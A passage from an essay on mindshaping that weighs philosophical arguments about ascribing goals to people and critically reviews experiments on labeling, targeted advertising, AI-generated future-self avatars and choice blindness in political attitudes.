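This claim is about evolution, and according to a review of Zawidzki's book in *Metapsychology*, children need not develop the two abilities in the same order. A more moderate thesis would be enough to explain how an adult's remark has an effect in the tutoring case. Westfall's *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds* works with such a thesis, that people regularly shape one another's beliefs, desires and emotions, whichever ability came first.

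Pierre Jacob doubts that mindreading is as hard as Zawidzki believes. In Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Jacob discusses a test in which a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another puppet moves the marble to a box, and an experimenter asks children where Sally will look for it. The expected answer is the basket. Zawidzki objects that someone might have told Sally about the move, and that a child who really understood belief would hesitate. Jacob replies that people can be entitled to a belief about someone's mind without ruling out every alternative, just as they can trust their eyesight without being able to show that it is reliable.

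Jacob's reply works only if people's quick judgements about other minds are reliable, and Zawidzki can attribute that reliability to shaping, which has made people similar. Peters offers another explanation. People use stereotypes to narrow down the possibilities, and many stereotypes are accurate because they reflect facts that were already there. Shaping may therefore make mindreading easier without being necessary for it.

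Zawidzki acknowledges a further difficulty, which he calls bootstrapping. Shaping people to meet one another's expectations seems to require someone who can already tell what those expectations are. Part of his answer, according to Huebner, is that early humans could have started with something simpler. Infants treat boxes, hands and teddy bears as agents that take the most efficient route to a goal, and doing so requires no understanding of belief. It is an open question whether such simple abilities are enough. Ildikó Király, another speaker at the 2026 symposium, asks whether young children can cooperate through imitation and teaching without a basic grasp of what others think.

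### Peters's case that shaping needs mindreading

Peters argues that neither ability comes first, because each depends on the other. The first part of the argument concerns what it takes to ascribe a mental state at all:

1. When people ascribe a desire to someone, they judge that the person has it. They do not just say so.
2. People cannot make themselves judge something true by deciding to. They need some evidence for it.
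3. So ascribing a desire normally involves looking for evidence that the person already has it, which is a form of mindreading.

Zawidzki and McGeer could reject the last step by saying that an ascription is about what a person has committed to, which anyone can tell from their public behaviour. A student who announces "I'm going to teach" takes on obligations, whatever is going on in their mind. *The origins of mindreading* (2020), which Zawidzki co-wrote, develops this idea by proposing that people first ascribed mental states to make such practical commitments explicit, so that they could coordinate and agree on joint goals. Peters answers that listeners also watch for signs of doubt. If the student sounded unconvinced, we would hesitate to hold them to the announcement.

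They could also say that people ascribe whatever desires they would like others to have. Peters accepts that wishes bias such judgements, but cites research by Ziva Kunda in which people reached the conclusions they wanted only when they could find evidence that seemed to support them. Will, for example, would find it hard to keep believing that Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker if Ron never touched the tools.

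The second part of Peters's argument concerns how strongly an ascription affects its target:

1. An ascription has more influence when its target thinks that the speaker really believes it than when the speaker seems only to wish it were true.
2. Speakers often cannot hide what they think, so they usually have to believe the ascription themselves.
3. The speaker needs mindreading to form that belief, and the target needs it to detect the speaker's conviction.
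4. So strong mindshaping depends on mindreading.

Peters imagines a mother who wants her son to be a gifted pianist. If he can tell that she only wishes he were gifted, he will expect her to be less disappointed when he plays badly, and so feel less pressure to live up to her words. In support, Peters cites a 1984 study by Swann and Ely of observers whose expectations conflicted with how people saw themselves. These expectations tended to become self-fulfilling only when the observers were certain of them and the people they observed were unsure about themselves. An adult with no doubts and a fifteen-year-old with no career in mind would meet both conditions.

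Even if all four steps are right, the speaker does not have to be accurate. An adult who confidently misreads a student will sound just as convinced as one who reads them correctly, and Peters allows that motives and values can distort mindreading. So an attribution may be most effective when the adult sincerely believes it, whether or not it is true. The argument also does not refute Zawidzki's evolutionary claim, because the people in these studies could already ascribe beliefs and desires, so their behaviour cannot show which ability evolved first. Peters makes a better case against the idea that people today ascribe mental states without caring much whether they are right.

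### Shaping behaviour or shaping minds

Jacob raises another problem, which applies to the tutoring student. Mindshaping is supposed to change minds, but it may only change behaviour. He borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs and branches that grow differently inside. A community could likewise produce a hundred young people who all tutor, volunteer and speak warmly of teaching, though some want to teach and others want to please their parents.

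One answer is that having a mind just means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Shaping a person's behaviour would then be enough to shape their mind, provided the behaviour carried over to new situations. Jacob points out that anyone who thinks there is more to a mind than that can't give this answer. It would also make it harder to distinguish adopting a goal from merely complying.

McGeer's account offers a better answer because the student takes part in the shaping. McGeer suggests that a value is a desire that a person thinks they ought to have and tries to live by, even when other desires are stronger. A student who comes to think they should want to teach, and gets up early to prepare lessons for that reason, has changed in more than outward behaviour. But they may still not want to teach. Huebner reports Zawidzki's observation that people find many kinds of conformity intrinsically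 rewarding, so the student may enjoy being the sort of person everyone expects, and might enjoy being a nurse just as much if everyone started expecting that instead.

Huebner thinks much human shaping resembles what happens in other animals, which learn to repeat what brings rewards and avoid what brings punishment. Praise for tutoring could work this way without giving the student any new idea of what they want. Philosophers have mostly debated these possibilities without measuring them. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) offers a mathematical account of how people influence one another, partly as a basis for laboratory experiments that would identify mindshaping and measure its effects.

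### Looping effects

An ascription can also change the category it puts people into. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. In a passage that Edenbaum Studio (2023) reposted, Hacking describes classified people as "moving targets" because they change in response to being studied, even though researchers treat each kind of person as having fixed properties. The old description no longer quite fits them, so researchers revise it, and people can then respond to the new one.

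One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality. According to Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, psychiatrists formalised multiple personality disorder as a diagnosis in the 1980s, as their profession moved towards symptom checklists. Medical textbooks now describe a very similar condition called dissociative identity disorder. The new name alone does not establish a loop, which would also require that patients changed in response to the diagnosis and that psychiatrists revised it because of those changes.

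A loop could start in the student's school if the staff set up a club for "future teachers" and invited pupils who were good with younger children. Members would learn to plan lessons and get used to talking about teaching as a career. After a few years, the staff might come to think of a future teacher as someone who plans lessons and has definite ambitions, and choose new members accordingly. A pupil who was merely good with children would then have to start talking about a career to get in.

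Westfall explains how such categories become entrenched, drawing on the philosopher Ron Mallon. A social role exists when a community has a label for a group of people and most members of the community know what others believe about that group. If people then treat the group differently, its members come to have more in common, which makes the label more useful for predicting their behaviour. Westfall argues that the same can happen with mental states, because people reward behaviour that fits their idea of a belief or desire and punish behaviour that does not. What counts as wanting to teach would then depend partly on local custom. Where everyone expects future teachers to volunteer, a student who would rather not volunteer might conclude that they do not want to teach after all.

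People can also accept a label but dispute what it requires of them. Fernández Castro's example is the neurodiversity movement, whose members may describe themselves as autistic while rejecting the assumption that autism is simply a deficit. Similarly, a student could agree that they want to teach but deny that this obliges them to work for free.

### How other people can keep a goal in place

Once people believe that the student wants to teach, they plan around it. The student's parents save for the training, the school keeps a tutoring place open, and a friend applies to the same college. None of them needs to pressure the student, but a change of mind would now disrupt their plans as well as the student's own.

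People may also hold the student to the goal. McGeer observes that when a chess player makes a baffling move, the opponent assumes that one of them has made a mistake and says so, instead of trying to work out what other game the player might be playing. Similarly, when someone says something and soon contradicts it, listeners usually object before they revise their view of what the person believes. If the student turned down a summer job in a school, the adult might ask, "Why would you do that, if you want to be a teacher?" The question treats the refusal as a lapse that the student has to explain, rather than as evidence that the student does not want to teach.

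The student can answer, since competent people, as McGeer notes, know how to offer excuses and explanations and how to argue about who has departed from the norms. Some departures are easier to explain than others. A person who contradicts themselves within a minute can offer little explanation, but a student who discovers geology at nineteen has an excellent reason to give up a plan they made at fifteen. A student who never agreed with the adult can say that too. But if the student once replied "Yes, I suppose I do," others have better grounds for holding them to the goal, so accepting an attribution aloud may do more to stabilise a goal than just hearing it.

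Carrying on may be easier than having to explain oneself. The philosopher Evan Westra, whom Westfall quotes, argues that when people have social incentives to profess a belief convincingly, the effects on how they think and act are likely to become habits. A student who tutors to avoid awkward questions could similarly get used to thinking like a teacher, and then keep tutoring without that pressure. But pressure to agree can also make adoption less likely, as Kelman found with the pupils who wrote about comic books.

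These pressures can continue after the adult who made the remark has left the student's life, so a student who keeps the goal may still be responding to other people. A better test would be whether the student keeps it after moving to a city where nobody has heard that they want to be a teacher.

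## Experiments that tell people what kind of person they are

Psychologists have usually given people a social label, such as "tidy" or "generous", rather than telling them what they want, and then watched what they did next. Someone who accepts the label "tidy" may come to want a tidy room. But they may also just describe themselves differently, or pick up a wrapper because the teacher is looking. So what we can learn from these experiments depends on whether the researchers measured people's goals, their descriptions of themselves or only their actions.

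### Tidy pupils and good mathematicians

Miller, Brickman and Bolen reported the classic experiment in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975). Adults repeatedly told one fifth-grade class that they were neat and tidy people, repeatedly told another that they should be neat and tidy, and left a third alone. According to *Attribution in Action* (2013), a retelling for managers, the principal stopped by to compliment the first class, the custodian left a note on the blackboard calling it the neatest in the school, and the teacher made similar comments. No one showed the pupils how to be tidy, rewarded them for it or gave them reasons.

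According to Cass (2014), the researchers first gave the pupils a written assignment, told them to put it in the bin afterwards, and counted how many did. The share was 15% in the class that would later be told it was tidy, 16% in the class that would be told it should be tidy, and 20% in the untreated class. After eight days of these remarks, the class called tidy had improved most, and it kept its gains in a test two weeks later. The class told it should be tidy improved a little, then fell slightly below the untreated class. *Attribution in Action* instead describes a test with sweet wrappers, and reports that telling pupils they should be tidy had no effect.

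Miller and colleagues suggest that lectures often fail because telling someone they should be tidy implies that they are not. Calling them tidy avoids the insult and hides the attempt to persuade. If so, part of the gap between the two classes may be due to the lectures working badly. A remark such as "tidy rooms are nicer to work in", which implies nothing about the pupils, would have been a fairer comparison.

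A bigger weakness is that each treatment went to only one classroom. Pupils copy one another, so thirty pupils in the same class don't provide thirty independent tests, and one popular child who starts picking up wrappers could change the result. The three classes began at similar levels, so it is unlikely that one was tidier from the start. But if the remarks had no effect and the classes changed for unrelated reasons, the class that was told it was tidy would still have had a one-in-three chance of coming out ahead.

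The researchers counted litter, which doesn't show why the pupils used the bin. A pupil might have done so because they now cared about the room, or because the principal thought the class was tidy and might come back. The follow-up took place at the same school, where the same adults still had the same opinion of the pupils. A better test would have been whether the pupils kept their bedrooms tidy, where those adults wouldn't see.

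Miller and colleagues then tried the method on second graders' arithmetic. Over eight days, the teacher read scripted remarks to each pupil or wrote them on the pupil's work. Some scripts attributed ability ("You seem to know your arithmetic assignments very well") and others attributed motivation ("You really work hard in math"). *Attribution in Action* reports average scores on a twenty-problem test, on which the pupils initially averaged about 15.

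| What the teacher's remarks did | Example | Score just after the eight days | Score two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed ability or motivation | "You really work hard in math." | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Told pupils how they should do | "You should be good at math." | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Praised the work | "I'm proud of your work." | 16 | 16 |

Praise raised scores by about one point and attribution by two and a half, so the benefit of attribution probably didn't come only from hearing something kind from the teacher. *Attribution in Action* puts the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores varied, at about one point, so the average pupil in the attribution group would have beaten roughly 98% of those told that they should do well. Differences that large are rare in education, so these figures need a replication before anyone relies on them.

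The scores also don't show that pupils had acquired a goal. Attributing ability and attributing motivation both worked better than persuasion or no treatment, but telling a child that they know their arithmetic doesn't attribute a goal to them. Pupils who heard either remark may have become more confident and given up less easily on hard problems. Every group's self-esteem rose, and the attribution groups' rose most, which fits that explanation. One of the scripts also ended with an instruction, "keep at it!"

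### Charitable donors

*Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) tested labels on individual adults. A canvasser for the Heart Association went door to door in two neighbourhoods of New Haven, Connecticut. She gave every donor a health leaflet and told about half of them, chosen at random, "You are a generous person." She told a random half of those who refused to donate that they were uncharitable. One to two weeks later, a man who did not know what she had told each person came to collect for multiple sclerosis.

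The donors she had called generous gave him 70 cents on average, compared with 41 cents from the other donors. More of them gave something (62% compared with 47%), and those who gave tended to give more. People she had called uncharitable gave 23 cents, compared with 33 cents from others who had refused her. That difference could easily be due to chance. Kraut suggests that people may have rejected the unflattering label, or that they were already giving so little that their donations could hardly fall further.

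The statistical evidence is weak. Kraut found that labels made people's second response more consistent with their first, but the result was significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction.

A worse problem is that the second canvasser failed to reach 38% of the donors whom the first canvasser had called generous, but only 17% or 18% of people in each of the other groups. Kraut had assumed in advance that whether someone was at home would be unrelated to the label. But some donors may have avoided answering the door because they felt they could hardly refuse after such praise.

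Judging from the group sizes, about 23 of the roughly 60 donors who were told they were generous went missing, compared with about 13 of the 75 other donors. If none of the missing people would have given anything, about 38% of the first group and 39% of the second would have donated the second time, and the gap in average gifts would shrink from 29 cents to 9. This is a harsh assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on the donors who were not reached.

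Kraut tested some rival explanations. One was that the label made people fond of charity canvassers in general. In a later telephone survey, people whom the first canvasser had called generous remembered her as more pleasant, but not the second canvasser, and their memories of him were unrelated to what they gave him. This is weak evidence because many people did not take part in the survey. Another possibility was that the compliment worked as a reward and made people more eager for approval. If so, it should have mattered more to them whether the second canvasser seemed to care about the cause. He did better when he acted keen than when he acted bored, but the difference was about the same for people who had received a label and people who had not.

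The second canvasser also asked for used goods for Goodwill, a charity that resells them. The label made no difference to what people gave. Kraut thought people saw Goodwill mainly as a way to get rid of things they no longer needed. Even so, if the first visit had given someone a general aim of helping others, they might have looked harder for something to donate.

One of Kraut's findings is hard to reconcile with the FIAT hypothesis. Among people who received no label, the amount they gave the first time was almost uncorrelated with the amount they gave the second time (−0.06). Kraut concluded that people don't usually infer their character from their behaviour unless something unusual makes them notice it. A stranger's compliment could be unusual enough, because it shows people their behaviour as an observer would see it. A defender of FIAT could reply that dropping some change into a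 tin is too slight an act for anyone to read a purpose into, whereas tutoring children for a year gives a person far more to interpret.

Kraut inferred a change in self-image from the donations without measuring it in the main experiment. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, measured both self-image and later helping. They asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and paid some of them $1. As Bem's theory predicts, those they paid were less likely to see themselves as altruistic and less likely to agree two days later to work on a canned food drive. But a person can agree to another request for a good cause out of consistency or politeness, without having made helping the homeless one of their aims.

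### Voters

Voting is a useful test because official records show who turned out, and people vote away from the person who labeled them. In an experiment reported in 1980, Alice Tybout and Richard Yalch interviewed people before an election. They told some, chosen at random, that their answers showed they were above-average citizens who were likely to vote, and told others that they were about average. The first group voted at a higher rate. Because the labels did not depend on people's answers, they were closer to arbitrary than those in Kraut's experiment. But calling people likely to vote was also a prediction, and some may have voted to live up to it.

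In a 2011 study, Christopher Bryan and colleagues gave people survey questions shortly before an election that referred either to "being a voter" or to "voting". In two elections, turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among people who had read the noun version. The researchers proposed that the noun made voting a chance to become, or remain, a kind of person that people admire.

Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in the 2014 primaries, publishing the results in 2016. The estimated difference between the two wordings was close to zero, and both did less to raise turnout than a short, ordinary message encouraging people to vote. Bryan's group objected that the elections were too different for a fair comparison, since being a voter may mean less to people in a primary that few are following.

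If that objection is right, the noun works only where people already value the identity it offers, and the effect may be too fragile to give many people a new goal. If it is wrong, the original result may have been due to chance in small samples. Either way, the survey questions do not tell people that they are voters or want to be, so the failed replication is only indirect evidence against explicit labels such as Tybout and Yalch's.

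### Advertisements as labels

Advertisers can label people implicitly through the ads they choose to show them. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied behavioural targeting, in which companies choose ads for people based on what they have searched for, read or bought online. They argue that people who know an ad is based on their behaviour can take it as a statement about themselves. An ad for expensive shoes then implies that the marketer thinks they have expensive taste. In these experiments, the researchers told people how their ad had been chosen, but no ad was based on anyone's browsing, so a person's actual taste could not have determined which ad they saw.

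Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes the four studies. In one, 188 college students spent ten minutes online planning a trip and, if they finished early, browsing whatever they liked. They then saw an ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing and others that it was based on details such as age and gender. A third group received no explanation, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016). Students who thought the ad was based on their browsing were more likely to say it implied that they had sophisticated food preferences, and said they would be more likely to buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who thought it was based on demographics were no more interested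 in the voucher than those who did not think the ad was targeted at them.

This comparison matters because both groups believed that someone had chosen the ad for them. A demographic ad reflects what people of a certain age and gender tend to like, whereas a behavioural ad seems to reflect what the particular person has done. But the students may also have reasoned that a company that had watched them browse would know what they would enjoy eating. They could then have wanted the voucher without changing their opinion of themselves.

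A study that used an ad for a luxury watch measured self-image more directly. People who believed the ad was based on their browsing rated themselves as more sophisticated than people who thought it was an ordinary ad.

Another study used an ad for an environmentally friendly speaker to test whether the label affected more than people's response to the product. People who thought their behaviour had prompted the ad described themselves as greener and were more interested in buying the speaker. They were also more willing to support an environmental charity, which is harder to explain as trust in a product recommendation. Accounts of the charity result differ. Ohio State University says that people were more likely to donate, while the researchers, writing in The Conversation, say that people were more interested in donating. Morgan, in *Behind the label*, refers to the amount they wanted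 to give. A stated wish to donate is closer to a goal than Kraut's coins were, but people can also more easily express one to please a researcher.

The fourth study tested whether a label has to fit a person to affect them. The researchers advertised hot chocolate as a drink for either outdoor or indoor occasions. The outdoor ad did not make people with no interest in outdoor activities feel outdoorsy or more interested in buying the drink. According to Oetting, an ad that correctly implied someone disliked the outdoors could make them feel even less outdoorsy. In this study, labels strengthened people's existing views of themselves, whether they saw themselves as outdoorsy or not.

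Summers and colleagues conclude that a label affects people only if it is plausibly connected to what they have done before. In Reczek's example, someone who hikes occasionally and sees an ad for hiking boots may come to think they are more outdoorsy than they had supposed, and buy the boots. Someone who never hikes would probably think the advertiser had made a mistake.

This condition helps protect people from arbitrary labels, but it is easy to meet. Ten minutes of planning a trip is little evidence of sophisticated taste in food, yet the students took the ad seriously. Everyone saw the same restaurant ad, so the students could learn nothing about their own tastes from it, just as a student learns nothing new from a remark an adult makes to every tutor.

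Outside the laboratory, many people do not realise when an ad is based on their behaviour. Advertisers mark such ads with a small blue triangle, but Oetting cites surveys in which only 6% to 37% of people recognised it. If people must know that an ad is targeted before they read it as a label, most such ads probably don't work as labels, although clearer disclosure could change that.

Some evidence suggests that algorithms can also make people see themselves in a worse light. In an experiment with 120 people, Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, found some support for the idea that unflattering personalised ads temporarily shift how people see themselves. The ads pointed to shortcomings, as ads for weight loss products or wrinkle creams do. Petro had expected the shift to happen because such ads make people feel watched, but found no sign of this.

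Petro also describes a 2018 study by French that is closer to the case of the tutoring student. Women received career recommendations supposedly based on their whole Facebook history, and the recommendations influenced how they saw themselves. A career recommendation suggests a goal more directly than an ad for a speaker does. But French's result concerns self-perception, and a woman could come to see herself as creative without looking for a creative job.

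### Conversations with a future self

The experiments described so far told people what they were like. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead had people talk to an AI-generated version of themselves, thirty years older, who had already made a choice and was living with it. An avatar that says "I'm you" and looks back with satisfaction on a career in medicine shows the person a version of themselves who wanted to be a doctor enough to become one, without telling them that they want to be one.

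The 192 participants were aged 18 to 28, and each was unsure about a real decision, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. They named two options and said which they were leaning towards. They then answered questions about their values and hopes, and supplied a photograph and a recording of their voice. The researchers used these to make an ageing portrait that spoke in the person's own voice. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the portrait's memories and its side of the conversation, and by design each future had turned out well.

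The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 37 to 40. One group thought the decision over as they normally would. Two groups met an avatar of a future self who had taken one of their two options, and a fourth met one avatar for each option. The fifth group also met a third avatar, which had taken a path generated by the system. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a passion for teaching might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering. Participants talked to their avatars for about seven to ten minutes and then said again which option they preferred.

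| Who the participants talked to | Change in stated choice | Participants who made it | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar for option A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Avatar for option B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Avatars for A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Avatars for A, B and a new option C | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The results for a single avatar fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.068 and 0.054), although Poonsiriwong and colleagues call them significant in their summary. For option A, the percentages represent seven of 38 people and three of 37, and differences that small often arise by chance. The paper also gives two different figures, 5.3% and 2.7%, for the share of the control group that moved to option B.

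The evidence is better for the third option. Eight of 40 people chose it, while one person in the control group ended up preferring something other than A or B. But no one suggested an alternative to the control group. A friend who had read the same questionnaire might also have thought of bioengineering, and some people may have chosen it because it was a good idea. To find out what the avatar added, researchers would have to suggest the same option in plain text, or have a stranger of the same age describe the same happy career. They would also have to match the time each group spent thinking, since the control group could move on whenever they liked.

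Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured stated choices within minutes of the conversation, so nobody knows whether anyone enrolled in the course or moved to the city they had chosen. People who changed their minds also reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who did not. In terms of the Rubicon model, they seem to have been comparing wishes, with few yet committed to one. The avatars did not make people feel closer to their future selves than ordinary reflection did. That feeling grew in every group, including the control group, with no significant differences between groups.

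### Whether a fitting label creates an aim or recalls one

If a label works only when it fits, it might be reminding people of a goal they already have, or it might be giving them a new one, which they accept because it makes sense of what they have done.

Some evidence favours the reminder explanation. In large field experiments, the American Red Cross received more donations when its appeals mentioned that the recipient had given before, and this worked better on regular donors than on occasional ones. Regular donors presumably already care about the charity, so they have more to be reminded of. The fourth advertising study also supports this explanation, since the label had no effect on people who had no interest in the outdoors.

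The tidy classroom is harder to explain as a reminder of what the pupils already wanted. Before the adults' remarks began, about 85% of the class had left their papers out of the bin, so the label was mostly false as a description of how they treated litter. The label might still have seemed plausible, because the pupils did not know the count and several adults agreed that the room was neat. But children who drop litter may still prefer a clean room, and the remarks could have reminded them of that. What the pupils did with their litter cannot rule this out, because it does not show what they wanted beforehand.

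A label can fit a person's past behaviour without matching a goal they already have, and most of these experiments do not separate the two conditions. Reczek's occasional hiker may have gone only because friends invited them. The label "outdoorsy" would then fit their behaviour even though they never aimed to spend time outdoors. If they start planning their own hikes after seeing the ad, it has given them that aim, or at least prompted them to form it. The FIAT hypothesis predicts that this is common. So the finding that labels must be plausible is compatible both with labels giving people new goals and with labels reminding them of existing ones, though at first it seems to support the reminder explanation.

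An experimenter could test whether labels remind people of aims they already have or create new ones. The experimenter would ask people how often they hike and, among many other questions, how much they want to, then weeks later call a random half of them outdoorsy. If labels only remind people, they should have more effect on those who already wanted to hike, and little on those who had only gone along with friends. If labels can create aims, they should affect this second group too. To measure an aim, the experimenter would need to check whether people organised hikes themselves and kept trying after a wet weekend. Another group should hear only "You've been hiking three times this year", because Kraut's results leave open whether people need the label or only need someone to point out what they have done.

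People may also find a fit where there was none. Petro describes interviews by Hautea and colleagues, published in 2020, with people who looked up the interests that Google or Facebook had listed for them. When an interest was surprising and seemed to have nothing to do with them, people often assumed that it reflected something they had done online, even if they couldn't remember doing it.

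## Experiments that give people false reports of their own choices

In choice-blindness experiments, a person makes a choice or answers a question. Researchers secretly alter the result, then ask the person to explain "their" decision. Someone who doesn't notice the change shows choice blindness. The false information seems to come from the participants themselves, unlike a canvasser's compliment, which people can dismiss as someone else's opinion.

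### Swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with a card trick. An experimenter showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. The participant pointed at the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. In some rounds, the participant then picked it up and explained why they had chosen it. In three of these rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other one, and handed over the face that the participant had just rejected.

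Participants objected at the time to only 13% of the switches. They noticed no more than 26%, even counting participants who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than those between similar ones. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) reports that almost all participants said at the end that they would notice if someone swapped their choice.

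Raters who did not know which faces had been switched found participants' explanations of the switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Those features cannot have caused the choice, so these explanations were confabulations, meaning sincere reasons that were not the real causes. Other participants described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising a woman's smile when the face they were shown looked solemn. They seem to have kept some memory of their real choice without noticing the switch.

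### Choosing a second time

A person can explain a choice they did not make without coming to prefer it. To test whether preferences changed, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people go through the same card trick and then choose between the same pairs again. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no switch, but only 57% of the time after a switch. When they had not noticed the switch, the figure was 44%, so more often than not they chose the face they had first turned down. They also rated these faces more highly when shown each face alone at the end of the experiment.

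This design avoids a flaw in older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more, including the kind of toaster-and-radio experiment that Cushman relies on. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice partly reveals what someone already liked, so ratings of chosen items can rise even if choosing has no effect. Chen and Risen showed this in 2010 by having people rate paintings twice before choosing between two of them. The paintings people later chose had already risen in the second rating. In the face experiment, the researchers picked at random which choices to reverse, so a preference people already had would have drawn them back to their original choice.

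To check whether participants had come to prefer a face because they looked at it for longer, the researchers had another group look at the rejected face for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. This group kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had received a switched photograph, so familiarity does not seem to explain the whole effect. However, only the people with switched photographs had to explain their choice, so the comparison does not separate the effect of believing that one made a choice from the effect of giving reasons for it.

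### False answers about politics

Critics of the 2005 study pointed out that few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. The researchers, at Lund University in Sweden, later altered people's answers to questions about morality and politics. In most of these studies, they debriefed participants soon afterwards, so they could not find out whether any change would last.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether false reports of people's political views still affected those views a week later. In the first experiment, 140 people recruited on a university campus used a tablet to mark, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with twelve proposals, such as moving control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then returned and went through four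 of the answers with them. The software had moved two of the marks, chosen at random from a set of target questions, to the other side of the scale. Someone who had agreed with free homework help for all pupils might now see a mark at 25, which meant disagreement.

Participants read each proposal aloud and said whether and how strongly they agreed with it. Half of them, again chosen at random, also had to explain why. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could press a button and draw a new one. Everyone answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

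Participants accepted 51.6% of the 277 altered answers and corrected the rest. Of the accepted answers, 73% were still on the false side of the scale a few minutes later, and 41% after a week. Only 11% of unaltered answers had changed sides after a few minutes, and 12% after a week.

The second experiment, with 232 people, produced similar results. Participants accepted 49.6% of 464 altered answers, and a week later 47% of the accepted answers were on the false side. The table gives approximate estimates from the two experiments combined.

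| What the participant did with the altered answer | Average move towards the false answer after a few minutes | Average move after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it without giving reasons | 20 points | 10 points |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30 points | 20 points |
| Corrected it, and did not have to give reasons | 3 points | 2 points |
| Corrected it, and had to give reasons | 4 points | 2 points |

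These figures overstate the effect of the alteration because they cover only the altered answers that people accepted, about half of the total. In the first experiment, people's average confidence in their original answer was 56 out of 100 for the alterations they accepted and 70 for those they corrected, and less confident opinions may be easier to change. A fairer test compares all the altered answers, accepted or corrected, with the unaltered ones. After a week, the altered answers had moved about 5 points further than the unaltered ones in the first experiment and 7 in the second. About 26% of altered answers had changed sides in the first experiment, compared with 12% of unaltered ones, and 27% compared with 17% in the second. The false reports did affect people's later answers, but much less than the results for accepted answers alone suggest.

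People may also have answered the later surveys partly by recalling what they had said before. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants had to reconcile their memory of their real answer with the false answer they had just seen. If they gave both equal weight, their new rating would fall about halfway between the two, which is roughly what happened after a few minutes. On this account, a participant could change their rating without having thought again about schools.

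### What giving reasons does

Earlier research had suggested that people can persuade themselves by arguing. In 1954, Janis and King found that people who argued aloud for a prediction were more likely to come to believe it than people who did not. But those speakers knew the experimenter had assigned them the position, whereas participants in the political experiments thought they were explaining their own views.

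One participant in a later study had strongly supported letting people download copyrighted material for their own use, but the software changed his rating from 85 to 10. He then argued for the altered rating, giving it more weight than the evidence of his own habits. He said it might sound strange for him to oppose downloading, since he did it all the time, but that it felt wrong when he thought about the income people in the entertainment industry were losing.

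Strandberg and colleagues suggest several ways that giving reasons might strengthen an answer a person has accepted. On a self-perception account, people who hear themselves argue for a position have more evidence that they hold it. They may also have thought about it more carefully, or felt committed to it after defending it in front of the experimenter. In the second experiment, people spent between 36 and 255 seconds giving their explanations, and among those who accepted the false answer, longer explanations were not associated with larger changes.

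Among people who eventually corrected the altered answer, those who took longer to do so moved slightly further towards the false position. The researchers had noticed informally that some participants began to argue for the altered answer before realising they disagreed with it.

Having to give reasons may also help people notice that an answer is wrong. In the first experiment, people who had to explain their answers corrected 53% of the altered ones, compared with 44% for those who did not. In the second, the figures were 56% and 46%. Neither difference was statistically clear, but if the effect is real, the people who still accepted a false answer after trying to defend it may have been those with the weakest opinions, which could account for part of the extra ten points in the table. Across all altered answers, asking for reasons added only about three points to the change, which was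 not statistically distinguishable from no effect in either experiment.

If an adult tells a student "You want to be a teacher" and then asks why, the student might find good reasons and become more attached to the idea, or might find none and realise that they do not want to teach.

### Who corrects the record

In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues studied which people correct false reports of their own answers. They asked 118 people about twelve contentious political issues, such as whether Sweden should abolish its monarchy. Each person then had to explain six of their answers, three of which had been altered. The software could move a mark anywhere on the other side of the scale, so an answer of 99 might become 1. Participants corrected 58.4% of the altered answers. Fifteen people corrected none of theirs, and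 27 corrected all three.

The researchers had measured how important each issue was to people and how sure they were of their view. A week earlier, they had also measured people's political interest and involvement, how much they liked demanding thought, and how much they valued being consistent. Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted whether someone would correct the false report. People who had marked a point near an end of the scale were more likely to object than those who had marked one near the middle.

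The other traits may still make a difference. The estimates for commitment to a view and for political involvement both leaned towards more correction, but they were too uncertain to be conclusive. In the second 2018 experiment, people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking corrected more answers, and confidence predicted correction as well as extremity did. The later study did not include the reflection test.

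Holding an extreme view also does not always protect people from accepting a false report of it. One woman gave a wealth tax a score of 93. After the software changed her score to 15, she argued that people who had studied and invested to get where they were should not be punished for earning more.

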